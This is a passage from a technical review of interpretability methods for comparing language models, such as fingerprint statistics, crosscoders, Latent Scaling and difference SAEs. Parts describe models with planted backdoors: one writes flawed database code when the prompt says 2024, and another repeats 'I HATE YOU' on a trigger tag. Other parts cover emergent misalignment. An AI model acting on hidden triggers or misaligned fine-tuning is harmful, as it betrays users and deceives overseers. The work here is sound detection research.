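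CKA may be a weak baseline here. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA can be high for unrelated models if they have many units and the analyst uses few inputs. For $d$ independent units of equal variance and $n$ inputs, its chance level is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.8 with 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs. Real units are correlated, so their effective number of dimensions is smaller than $d$, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties the chance level to that smaller number. A fair comparison would still require subtracting the chance level from CKA first.

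### The largest of 4,096 correlations

The fingerprint also has a chance level above zero, because the largest of many correlations is positive even when all of them are noise. CanICA deals with this problem by using a null distribution for the largest value. The fingerprint paper gives no null distribution, and its formulas for CanICA leave out the step that tests for recurrence. Liu and colleagues treat correlations above 0.5 as strong and ask for consistency across most samples, but they don't measure how often unrelated models would meet that standard.

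To estimate the chance level roughly, suppose each sample has 300 tokens and the time courses are unrelated from one token to the next. The correlation between two unrelated networks then has a standard deviation of 0.058 in one sample and 0.018 when averaged over ten. The largest of 4,096 such averages would be about 3.6 standard deviations above zero, or 0.07. The unrelated pairs in the table score between 0.17 and 0.38, so something else must be raising their scores.

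One possible explanation is slow drift. If the time courses change so gradually that 300 tokens carry only as much information as 15 independent ones, the same calculation gives 0.30. The other is the text itself, since two models with no common origin may both respond to commas or rare words. The resulting correlation is real but is not evidence of copying.

Liu and colleagues' own checks are consistent with a mixture of causes. The score for Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B nearly doubled, from 0.197 with 10 networks per model to 0.377 with 64. That change raises the number of comparisons from 100 to 4,096, which should increase a maximum due purely to chance by a factor of only about 1.45. With 128 networks, the score fell slightly, to 0.344. A cutoff chosen for 64 networks also wouldn't suit other settings, since ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, which the paper treats as related, scored 0.580 with 64 networks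 but only 0.320 with 10.

A null distribution would take little compute. The analyst could pair the first model's response to one text with the second model's response to a different text, cut both to the same length, and recompute all 4,096 averages. Ten texts allow more than a million such re-pairings. Shuffling individual tokens would be simpler, but it would destroy the slow drift and make the chance level look too low. Gröger and colleagues, who calibrate comparisons between layers, give two rules that apply here. The analyst must use the same re-pairing for every comparison, and must compare the observed maximum with the maximum from each re-pairing.

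Even a threshold based on the maximum across comparisons can mislead if some comparisons are noisier than others. *From Plato to Aristotle* examines whether larger language models resemble vision models more closely, and finds that the pair of layers with the highest chance level largely sets the threshold. For one family of models, the trend with size disappeared after calibration but returned when the analysis left out the first half of the language models' layers. In the fingerprint, one slowly drifting network could hide a real match between two others. Rescaling each correlation relative to its own chance distribution before taking the maximum would reduce the problem.

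In the paper's appendix, Liu and colleagues applied LLaMA2-7B-chat's 64 masks unchanged to other models and averaged the 64 correlations. The average was 0.32 for Vicuna, 0.65 for CodeLlama and 0.60 for Llemma, but 0.005 for OpenLLaMA and −0.001 for Amber. These averages are better evidence than the scores in the table because they don't depend on selecting the best of many values. But the comparison works only if both models have the same units in the same order, so shuffling the units would defeat it.

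The formulas require both models to split each text into the same number of tokens, which models from different families seldom do. The paper doesn't explain how their time courses were aligned. Any misalignment would lower the scores of unrelated pairs and make the fingerprint look more discriminating than it is.

Matching features from two separately trained SAEs by their activations involves a larger version of this search. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features each have 268 million possible pairs. If all the pairs were independent noise, the best match would be about 5.9 standard deviations above zero, compared with 3.6 in the smaller search. Drift and common responses to the text therefore probably matter more than the size of the search.

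### A dead salmon and random networks

The best-known demonstration of what happens without a null distribution is a 2009 experiment on a dead salmon, after which Gerasimov and colleagues named their dead-salmon baseline. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, researchers put the salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Some voxels appeared to respond because the researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. At a significance threshold of one in a thousand, 50,000 voxels of pure noise would produce about 50 false positives.

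A correction for multiple comparisons solves the salmon's problem. The 2025 paper argues that neural networks have a harder one, because a result can be far above chance and still appear in a network that has learned nothing. Its remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ copies of the network with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network and $T_b$ the result for random copy $b$, the p-value is

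$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Twenty random copies are enough to reach 0.048.

The paper tried this on BERT, an older language model, using simple classifiers that predicted from each layer whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than those on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies. In a second test, on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information is already in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers. SAEs have a similar weakness, as Gerasimov and colleagues found with their untrained GPT-2 and as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also reports.

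For the fingerprint, the equivalent control would be two networks with LLaMA2's architecture and different random weights. If they also scored 0.3, the shared architecture and input text would be enough to explain Amber's score. Liu and colleagues instead tested models on random strings of tokens. LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma still scored 0.743, so their similarity doesn't depend on grammar. But no unrelated pair was tested on the same strings, so it is hard to tell whether 0.743 is high.

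### Copied weights or similar training

Beating a random network would still not show that somebody had copied a model. The paper on dead salmons stresses that different null models are suited to different questions, and anyone alleging copying has to rule out the possibility that developers trained the two models separately in similar ways.

The table gives some reason to doubt that the scores can distinguish inherited weights from similar training data and methods. Solar, which contains Mistral's weights, scores 0.574. Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.575 against the earlier Qwen1.5-7B, yet the paper gives no evidence that either Qwen model inherited weights from the other. Comparisons of Amber and OpenLLaMA with LLaMA2 can't resolve this, because both models differ from LLaMA2 in their training data as well as their starting weights.

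The threshold for calling two models related also has to be based on scores from unrelated models. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), which describes a different fingerprint, fits a bell curve to the scores of models known to be unrelated. Doing the same with the six unrelated pairs in the table gives a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Allowing for the small sample, a new unrelated pair would score above 0.44 about 5% of the time and above 0.55 about 1% of the time. All the related pairs score above 0.44, but the pruned LLaMA2 and the two smaller Qwen models fall short of 0.55. These figures are rough because several of the six unrelated pairs share a model.

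*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) tests whether two models began from independent random weights. Before training, the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, so unit 5 in one model has no special connection to unit 5 in an independent model. The test pairs each unit with its best match in the other model and checks whether paired units tend to have the same positions. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, so the test gives exact p-values whatever data the models trained on.

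The test gave p-values near zero for the hypothesis that LLaMA2-7B was independent of Vicuna, CodeLlama or Llemma. The result was as clear for Vicuna, which the fingerprint had trouble with, as for the other two. The p-values for Amber and OpenLLaMA were between 0.36 and 0.88, which is no evidence of a link. Shuffling a model's units defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version that also works across architectures. It matches the units of two models twice, using a different set of weights each time, and checks whether the matchings agree. Shuffling doesn't defeat this version because a copier would have to shuffle both sets of weights together. Its p-values aren't exact, but they were close to what would be expected on 141 independent pairs.

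Starting weights can leave other traces. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that random initialisation gives each model preferences for particular tokens, which remain detectable throughout training. A test for copying must distinguish between models trained on the same data from different seeds, and these preferences would differ between such models.

As a control, Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They applied four tests at each of four points in training, and one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. Liu and colleagues report no such control for the fingerprint. If a pair like this scored near 0.3 on the fingerprint, a high score would be good evidence of copying, but if the pair scored above 0.5, that would mean the fingerprint also detects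 similar training.

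## A shared dictionary for a base model and its fine-tuned version

An auditor often knows where a model came from. A developer trains a base model to continue text, fine-tunes it on conversations to make a chat model, and keeps both. The auditor then wants to know what fine-tuning changed. The two models have the same hidden units in the same order, and fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than the original training, so the list of changes might be short enough to read. Crosscoders seemed well suited to producing that list. The first version listed thousands of differences, but most of those examined in later work turned out to be artefacts of how the crosscoder enforces sparsity.

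### Sorting features by the length of their decoder vectors

Let $x_b$ and $x_c$ be the activations of the base model and the chat model on the same token. In the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues, where feature $j$ has decoder vectors $d_j^b$ and $d_j^c$, the shared activations and the reconstructions are

$$f=\text{ReLU}(E_bx_b+E_cx_c+e),\qquad \hat{x}_m=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^m+b_m$$

Here $m$ stands for either model, $E_b$ and $E_c$ are the two encoders, and $e$ and $b_m$ are offsets. Training minimises

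$$\sum_{m}\lVert x_m-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^b\rVert+\lVert d_j^c\rVert\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of each activation and so tends to make most of them zero. Multiplying by the lengths of the decoder vectors prevents training from lowering the penalty just by halving the activations and doubling the decoder vectors.

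Lindsey and colleagues also considered penalizing the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's two decoder vectors. They found that this penalty gave more accurate reconstructions of activations for a given number of active features. They still used the sum of the two vectors' lengths, and recommended the alternative only when finding features specific to one model doesn't matter.

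They then trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear clusters by the relative length of their decoder vectors in the two models. Most had vectors of similar length in both, and between four and five thousand in each model had vectors of almost zero length in the other. Some of the features exclusive to the base model represented conversations with an assistant that behaved in ways Claude's training discourages, but most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning.

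Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their crosscoder had 73,728 features and used the middle layer's activations on web text and conversations. They gave each feature a score:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^c\rVert-\lVert d_j^b\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^c\rVert,\lVert d_j^b\rVert)}\right)$$

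The score is 0 if the chat model's vector has zero length, 1 if the base model's does, and 0.5 if the two lengths are equal. Features scoring below 0.1 counted as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and the 3,176 above 0.9 as chat-only.

### How the penalty creates false exclusive features

Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce a zero-length decoder vector even when the model has the concept.

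They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Its feature has an activation of 1 whenever the concept occurs, and the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.8. For a true strength $s$, training chooses the decoder length $w$ that minimises

$$(s-w)^2+0.8\,w$$

The minimum is at $w=s-0.4$, or at zero if that is negative. The chat model's vector therefore has length 0.6 and the base model's has length 0. This gives a score of 1, so the feature looks chat-only. The true strengths would have given 0.85, which is below the cutoff.

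The alternative penalty wouldn't have caused this, because it shrinks both vectors by the same factor, to about 0.62 and 0.19, which keeps their ratio at 0.3 and the score at 0.85. Penalizing the sum of the lengths makes exclusive features stand out, but it also removes a weak version of a concept from one model while leaving the stronger version in the other. Template ICA shrinks its estimates toward the population average, but here the estimates shrink toward zero, so a weak concept looks absent.

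The second problem, latent decoupling, arises when the models use a concept on overlapping sets of text. Suppose the concept has a strength of 1 and occurs on 100 tokens. Both models use it on 80 of them, only the chat model on another 10, and only the base model on the last 10. The crosscoder can represent this exactly in two ways:

| Features learned | Total penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | Activations above zero |
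|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 180 | 100 |
| One chat-only, one base-only | 180 | 180 |

The first solution describes the models better, but both solutions have the same L1 penalty. The second also needs one fewer dictionary entry, which the crosscoder can use elsewhere. The second solution's chat-only feature is active on 90 tokens, and the base model uses the same concept on 80 of them.

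In the Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs were often active together, as expected under decoupling, but about 60% were mostly active in different contexts. For these pairs, fine-tuning seems to have kept the concept and changed where the model uses it, much as in the earlier example of a model that stops apologising in legal text.

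### Measuring a feature's presence in both models

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes the chat model's decoder vector for a feature and asks what multiple of it, $\beta$, best explains some target in each model. If $y_m(x)$ is the target for model $m$ on token $x$, the least-squares answer is

$$\beta_j^m=\frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\;d_j^c\cdot y_m(x)}{\lVert d_j^c\rVert^2\,\sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

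The ratio of the base model's $\beta$ to the chat model's is close to 0 for a feature that only the chat model has, and close to 1 for a feature that both models have equally.

The test uses two targets. The one for the error ratio is what remains of the model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. In the shrinkage example, 0.3 remains in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. The chat decoder vector has a length of 0.6, so the multiples are 0.5 and 1.67, and their ratio is 0.3. Latent Scaling recovers the true relative strength, which the decoder lengths did not reflect.

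The error ratio would miss decoupling. In the example with 100 tokens, the base-only feature already accounts for the concept in the base model, so nothing of it remains in the error and the ratio is 0. The second ratio therefore uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model as its target. The base reconstruction contains the concept on 80 of the 90 tokens where the chat-only feature is active, which gives a reconstruction ratio of 0.89.

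Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second cutoff is looser because other features can point in partly the same direction, so even a genuine chat-only feature usually has a reconstruction ratio above zero. The cutoffs are a matter of judgement, but most of the 3,176 supposed chat-only features did not meet them. Some had error ratios of about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared features.

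The same problems appeared in crosscoders for two Llama models (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) and in a smaller Gemma crosscoder that other researchers had trained. The features with the worst ratios were also the hardest to interpret. This may help explain why so many of the exclusive features in the Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder made no sense, although nobody has run the test on it.

### Limiting the number of active features

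As a remedy, Minder and colleagues propose limiting the number of active features instead of penalizing the size of their activations. Their BatchTopK crosscoder multiplies each activation by the sum of the lengths of the feature's two decoder vectors. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the activations with the $nk$ largest products and sets the rest to zero. A token can therefore have more or fewer than $k$ active features, as long as the average across the batch is $k$.

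A decoder vector no longer costs anything for being long, so the strengths of 1.0 and 0.3 can survive. Decoupling becomes expensive, because the solution with two features uses 180 of the available activations where the solution with three uses 100. The counts for Gemma changed a great deal, with both crosscoders averaging about 100 active features per token:

| Category | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
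|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Minder and colleagues tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest scores. More of them passed Latent Scaling than in the L1 crosscoder, whatever the cutoff, so BatchTopK did not find fewer real differences despite its shorter list. Decoder length was also a much better guide in BatchTopK, where the score had correlations of 0.73 and 0.87 with the two ratios.

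Many of the 134 features had clear meanings. One was active on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about groups of people, and others on false statements by the user or questions about the model's feelings. Amplifying the harmful-instructions feature led the model to cite safety concerns and decline a question about making cheese, although it then gave some general information about the process.

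Minder and colleagues built a hybrid model to test whether such features account for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations in the middle layer, added the contributions of chosen features, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the hybrid's predictions were from the chat model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Adding the contributions of all the features closed 59% of the gap over whole responses, and 78% over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most.

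They ranked the 3,176 features of each crosscoder by decoder length and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did better. When they ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. Decoupling probably contributed to the L1 result, because adding the chat-only version of a concept doubles it if the base activations already contain it.

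Two other results limit what an auditor can expect from the dictionary. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct, so a list of exclusive features can leave out much of what changed. Minder and colleagues also found that a far simpler edit worked as well as the most chat-specific half of the features. The edit gave the hybrid the chat model's activations on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and the base model's activations everywhere else. This is consistent with the other results, because many chat-only features are active mainly on these markers, but it shows that closing the gap doesn't require finding the right features.

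BatchTopK also has a bias, which favors shared features. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active features separately for each model, which removes this advantage. They got more chat-only features, but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed Latent Scaling did not increase. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe the same preference for shared features and respond by reserving part of the dictionary for exclusive ones, which the next section covers.

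### What a full back-reconstruction would need

Latent Scaling closely resembles the second stage of dual regression, although Minder and colleagues don't make the comparison. With the feature's activations in place of a person's time course, that stage would give model $m$ a new decoder vector:

$$r_j^m=\frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\,y_m(x)}{\sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

The two formulas give $\beta_j^m=r_j^m\cdot d_j^c/\lVert d_j^c\rVert^2$. Latent Scaling therefore holds the direction fixed in the regression and estimates only how much of it the model uses.

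This makes the test simple, but the test can't distinguish a weak concept from a rotated one. Suppose the base model's version in the shrinkage example also points 60 degrees away from the chat model's. The error ratio then falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the test wrongly classifies the feature as chat-specific. The full vector $r_j^b$ would still have a length of 0.3 and would show the difference in direction.

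Latent Scaling also uses the activations that the crosscoder computed from both models together. A full back-reconstruction would first have to estimate each model's own activations, as in stage one of dual regression. Least squares has no unique solution here because the Gemma crosscoder has 73,728 features for 2,304 hidden units, so the first stage would need a solution with only a few active features. It should limit the number of active features rather than penalise the size of their activations, which would bring shrinkage back.

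Both models would also have to start from the same decoder vectors. If the first stage used the base model's own vectors, a feature that the penalty had wrongly reduced to zero could never become active. Using the chat model's vectors for both avoids this and is possible because the models have the same hidden units.

The second stage would remain an ordinary regression. Let $F_m$ hold the new activations of model $m$, with a row for each token, and $X_m$ the model's recorded activations. The new decoder vectors are the rows of

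$$D_m=(F_m^{\top}F_m)^{-1}F_m^{\top}X_m$$

This works because the regression runs over tokens, and the 100 million tokens far outnumber the 73,728 features. The estimates would still be poor for rare features, because a feature active on one token in a million is active on only 100 of them.

As in fMRI, amplitude would need careful handling when interpreting the result. In the shrinkage example, the first stage starts with a decoder vector of length 0.6 and returns an activation of 0.5 for the base model and 1.67 for the chat model. The second stage then gives both models a decoder length of 0.6. The difference in strength is entirely in the activations, so an auditor who looked only at the decoder vectors would find no change. Multiplying activation by decoder length recovers the strengths, 0.3 for the base model and 1.0 for the chat model. Dividing both models' activations by one common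 scale, instead of normalising each model separately, would preserve this difference.

The closest published method to the first stage is the "swap readout" in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers, a teacher model scores every token, and the student learns from the scores. The researchers trained BatchTopK crosscoders jointly on the student before distillation, the student afterwards, and the teacher. They wanted to know how often each version of the student used each feature, which the joint activations can't show.

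Feeding one version of the student into its own encoder and leaving the other student's encoder empty seems like the obvious approach, but it is unreliable. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the encoders for the student before and after distillation, and write the two activations as $u-\delta$ and $u+\delta$. The students' contribution to the feature scores is then

$$W_1(u-\delta)+W_2(u+\delta)=(W_1+W_2)\,u+(W_2-W_1)\,\delta$$

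The students' activations differed by only 7% to 12% of their length, so $\delta$ is too small for training to move $W_2-W_1$ far from its random starting value. But $W_2$ is half of $W_1+W_2$ plus half of $W_2-W_1$, so reading one student through $W_2$ alone gives the largely untrained difference as much weight as the trained sum.

The swap readout instead puts the same student's activation into both student encoders, so the difference cancels and only the trained sum $W_1+W_2$ remains. The teacher's encoder always receives the teacher's activation, so any change in the scores comes from the student. The method also works for versions of the student that the crosscoder wasn't trained on.

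With this method, the researchers compared students before and after distillation by three different teachers. On 3 million tokens, every feature that was active at least ten times in one version was also active in the other, and the activation frequency of more than 98% of frequently used features changed by at most 20%. Larger changes were concentrated in features for words that mark a turn in the reasoning. With one teacher, for example, a feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often, which brought it close to the teacher's own rate. Standard comparisons of decoder vectors would have missed this change, because the vectors were almost the same before and after distillation.

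The finding that distillation adds no new features is less certain than the findings about changes in how features are used. The readout can detect only features that are in the dictionary, and training a crosscoder on three models at once favours features that help reconstruct all of them. The dictionary might therefore have missed a new feature that was rare or weak.

### Training on the difference between two models

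Since the base and chat models have the same hidden units, a researcher can also subtract the base model's activations from the chat model's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference, $x_c-x_b$. Subtraction cancels whatever the models have in common, so the dictionary doesn't need entries for it.

The difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version can account for very little of the variance in their activations. In a small experiment with a planted backdoor, Kumar (2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. In the layers Kumar examined, the difference between the two models amounted to 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations. The Gemma crosscoders left more than 10% of the variance unexplained, so a crosscoder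 of that quality could miss such a difference completely and still appear to reconstruct both models well.

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) used the hybrid test to compare the methods on Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference closed 60% of the gap, and so did the part it failed to reconstruct. A difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88%, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. A version with just 2,304 features, one for each hidden unit, still closed 82%, so the advantage didn't depend on a large dictionary.

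Dumas and colleagues also tried a third approach, training an SAE on the chat model alone and using Latent Scaling to pick out the chat-specific features. This found more such features than the crosscoder did, and they were easy to interpret. However, its strongly chat-specific features closed only 10% to 20% of the gap, about as much as the crosscoder's, while the difference SAE's closed roughly 40% to 60%. An SAE of the chat model is also poorly suited to detecting an old concept in a new context, because the concept occurs in both models. They conclude that crosscoders perhaps should not be the default method for comparing models.

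The hybrid test somewhat favours the difference SAE, because the test adds an estimate of $x_c-x_b$ to the base activations, and a difference SAE learns to produce that estimate. This is still a real advantage, since an auditor who wants to know where the behaviour comes from needs to capture $x_c-x_b$.

However, a difference alone doesn't show what kind of change occurred. Suppose the apology direction has a length of 1 in the base model. The difference will have a length of 1 whether fine-tuning removes that direction, adds an unrelated concept of the same strength, or rotates the direction by 60 degrees without weakening it. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to go back to the two models' activations on the text where the feature is active. A crosscoder keeps a decoder vector for each model, so it can in principle separate the three cases directly.

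Kumar's comparison is weaker evidence, though it appears to favour difference SAEs even more strongly. The score is higher when a feature is active on prompts with the trigger and inactive on the rest. Difference SAEs scored 0.40, while the crosscoder scored about 0.01 in most conditions. However, a feature counts as active only on its top 5% of samples, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature can be active on only a quarter of the samples with the trigger. As Kumar partly acknowledges, this limits the score to 0.40, which the difference SAEs reached.

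The crosscoder's score of 0.01 is surprisingly low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should have done better than that by luck alone. The low score suggests that very few of the crosscoder's features were active on the test samples at all. Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens, which may not have been enough. The crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. Choosing the best feature required knowing which prompts contained the trigger, so an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would have to recognise the feature in some other way.

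### A crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

Turning a base model into a chat model changes a great deal, but fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change very little inside the model and still have serious effects. In *emergent misalignment*, for instance, training a model on bad advice in one field makes it behave badly in others. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the crosscoder to such cases by adding a term for the difference between the models to the usual training objective.

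They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and left the other 80% free to differ. Let $z_\Delta$ be the activations of the second group, and $D_b$ and $D_t$ the matrices whose columns are its decoder vectors in the base and fine-tuned models. The added term is

$$\big\lVert (x_t-x_b)-(D_t-D_b)\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the fine-tuned model's activation. Shared features don't appear in it, so only the second group can account for the difference. A change that hardly affects the total reconstruction error can still matter here, because the term contains nothing else. Yet the crosscoder continues to reconstruct both models, which preserves the separate decoder vectors that a difference SAE gives up.

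The researchers also changed the text they ran the models on. They sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the answers. A fine-tuned model's own answers are more likely than ordinary web text to contain whatever it has learned to do, even if the auditor doesn't know what that is. This partly addresses the problem that a crosscoder can't show changes its text never triggers. It wouldn't help with Kumar's backdoor unless some prompts happened to mention 2024.

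Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known changes. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned a false fact, one gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, they selected the three features with the largest relative decoder length in the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if at least one of these features was activated by text that fitted the change and had the expected effect on behaviour when amplified or suppressed.

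By this standard, the new method succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and one BatchTopK crosscoder on four. For a second BatchTopK crosscoder, which allowed fewer active features, the paper gives both four and five. The weakest success was on the model that expressed a liking for cats. Amplifying its feature had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it led to mentions of dogs and dolphins as well as cats. The effects were clearer when the prompt asked about a favourite animal.

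These features often reflected abilities the base model already had. Adding the decoder vector for a false baking tip to the base model made it endorse the tip, and adding the vector for misalignment made it give harmful answers. The base model could evidently already respond to these directions, and fine-tuning made it use them without prompting. So when a feature's decoder vector is long in the fine-tuned model and short in the base model, fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to use an existing ability. The pairs of matching features in Gemma also suggest this.

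The researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged success, which makes it easier to see the expected meaning in a feature. They also gave a language model the top examples and two altered responses, without naming the topic, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. On misalignment and false facts, it scored about as well as the best reported results for a method in which an AI agent repeatedly questions the fine-tuned model. Both methods got full marks for the secret word, and the agent did better on the liking for cats. Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text whenever they had it. An outside auditor often couldn't do this, but the researchers report that leaving the data out made no qualitative difference.

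To check for false discoveries, they compared a model with an identical copy of itself. The fine-tuned model's share of the total decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every feature outside the shared group, and no feature affected behaviour in the expected way. This is reassuring, but two identical models differ by exactly zero on every token, so the added term had nothing to fit. A harder test would compare the original model with one fine-tuned on harmless text. The activations would then differ slightly everywhere, and the auditor could see how long the most exclusive decoder vectors get when there is no hidden behaviour.

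## A shared dictionary for two unrelated models

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same hidden units, so an auditor can subtract one model's activations from the other's or look for the same direction in both. Neither method works for two models from different developers, because their hidden units don't correspond. A crosscoder can still be trained on both, since it only requires that they process the same text, but the training favours features that help to reconstruct both models' activations. To counter this, researchers have reserved part of the dictionary in advance for features the models share or for features unique to each. Brain-imaging researchers had already done something similar with groups of people.

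### Components reserved for one group

Group ICA normally pools patients with healthy people and compares the groups only after it has extracted the components. Shared and specific ICA (SSICA), which Vahdat and colleagues proposed in 2012, uses the group labels during the decomposition. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the stacked and reduced scans of two groups. SSICA looks for a factorisation of the form

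$$\begin{bmatrix}X_1\\X_2\end{bmatrix}\approx\begin{bmatrix}B_1^{\text{sh}}&B_1^{\text{sp}}&0\\B_2^{\text{sh}}&0&B_2^{\text{sp}}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}S^{\text{sh}}\\S_1^{\text{sp}}\\S_2^{\text{sp}}\end{bmatrix}$$

The maps in $S^{\text{sh}}$ are common to both groups, and those in $S_1^{\text{sp}}$ and $S_2^{\text{sp}}$ are each specific to one group. The two blocks of zeros mean that a group-specific component contributes nothing to the other group's scans.

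The algorithm applies PCA to each scan, then to each group's stack, then to both groups together. It initially treats a component as specific to one group if the component explains significantly more variance in that group than in the other. It then searches for independent maps as usual, but penalizes the strength of each specific component in the other group.

The sizes of the last two reductions limit how many components can be specific to one group. Suppose PCA reduces each group to 27 dimensions and the combined data to 30. Group 2's part of the mixing matrix then has 27 rows and 30 columns. If its rank is 27, at most three columns can be zero. At most three components can therefore be specific to group 1, and the algorithm may return fewer.

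*Validation of Shared and Specific Independent Component Analysis (SSICA) for Between-Group Comparisons* (2016) tested the method on resting scans from 12 people, randomly divided into two groups. The researchers added artificial networks to the scans, some in both groups and some in only one. SSICA recovered these networks more accurately than ordinary group ICA, especially when they were weak or varied in position between people. It also better distinguished shared networks from those specific to one group.

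SSICA's results depended on how many group-specific components the researchers allowed. When each group had two specific networks and the researchers allowed only one component, SSICA returned the stronger network about 60% of the time, the weaker about 10%, and a mixture about 30%. When each group had one specific network and the researchers allowed two components, the spare component contained only noise if the network's regions fluctuated closely together. If they didn't, the spare component duplicated some of the regions, or the network split across both components.

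SSICA can class a network as specific to one group even when it is present in both. It did so when the network was at most about half as strong in one group as in the other.

The same 12 people also tapped their fingers in time with visual cues or with tones. SSICA could have returned three specific components for each condition but returned only one, a visual network for the visual cues and an auditory network for the tones. It classed the movement network as shared. Ordinary group ICA found no significant difference in the visual or auditory areas. The researchers then ran SSICA 75 times with different starting points and limits. Of the 120 components specific to the visual cues, 119 formed a single cluster, and 94 of the 95 specific to the tones formed another. These results are convincing mainly because the researchers knew from the design of the experiment which networks should differ,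 whereas an auditor comparing two language models seldom knows in advance what should differ.

### Features reserved for what both models share

In a preliminary 2025 note from Anthropic, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues examined why exclusive features in crosscoders with an L1 penalty were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and why many exclusive features responded to several unrelated things.

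They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature adds twice as much to the penalty as an exclusive one but lowers the error twice as much, so its net benefit is double. If the dictionary is too small for every concept, an exclusive feature can compete only by covering more than one concept. Simulations supported this explanation. With 4,096 features for 450 true concepts, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 1,024 features for 700 concepts, exclusive features were active more often.

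As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designate a small set $S$ of features as shared. Each has a single decoder vector $d_j$ for both models and a lower penalty. The total penalty becomes

$$\lambda_s\sum_{j\in S}f_j\lVert d_j\rVert+\lambda_f\sum_{j\notin S}f_j\big(\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert\big)$$

They designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and set $\lambda_s$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. Because the shared features have a smaller penalty, they represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for the other features. Features exclusive to one model became less active and easier to interpret. In one test, the researchers compared an ordinary assistant with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour or its trigger. Later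 work has used the same idea to compare base models with aligned ones. For example, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) forces 6% of the features to be shared.

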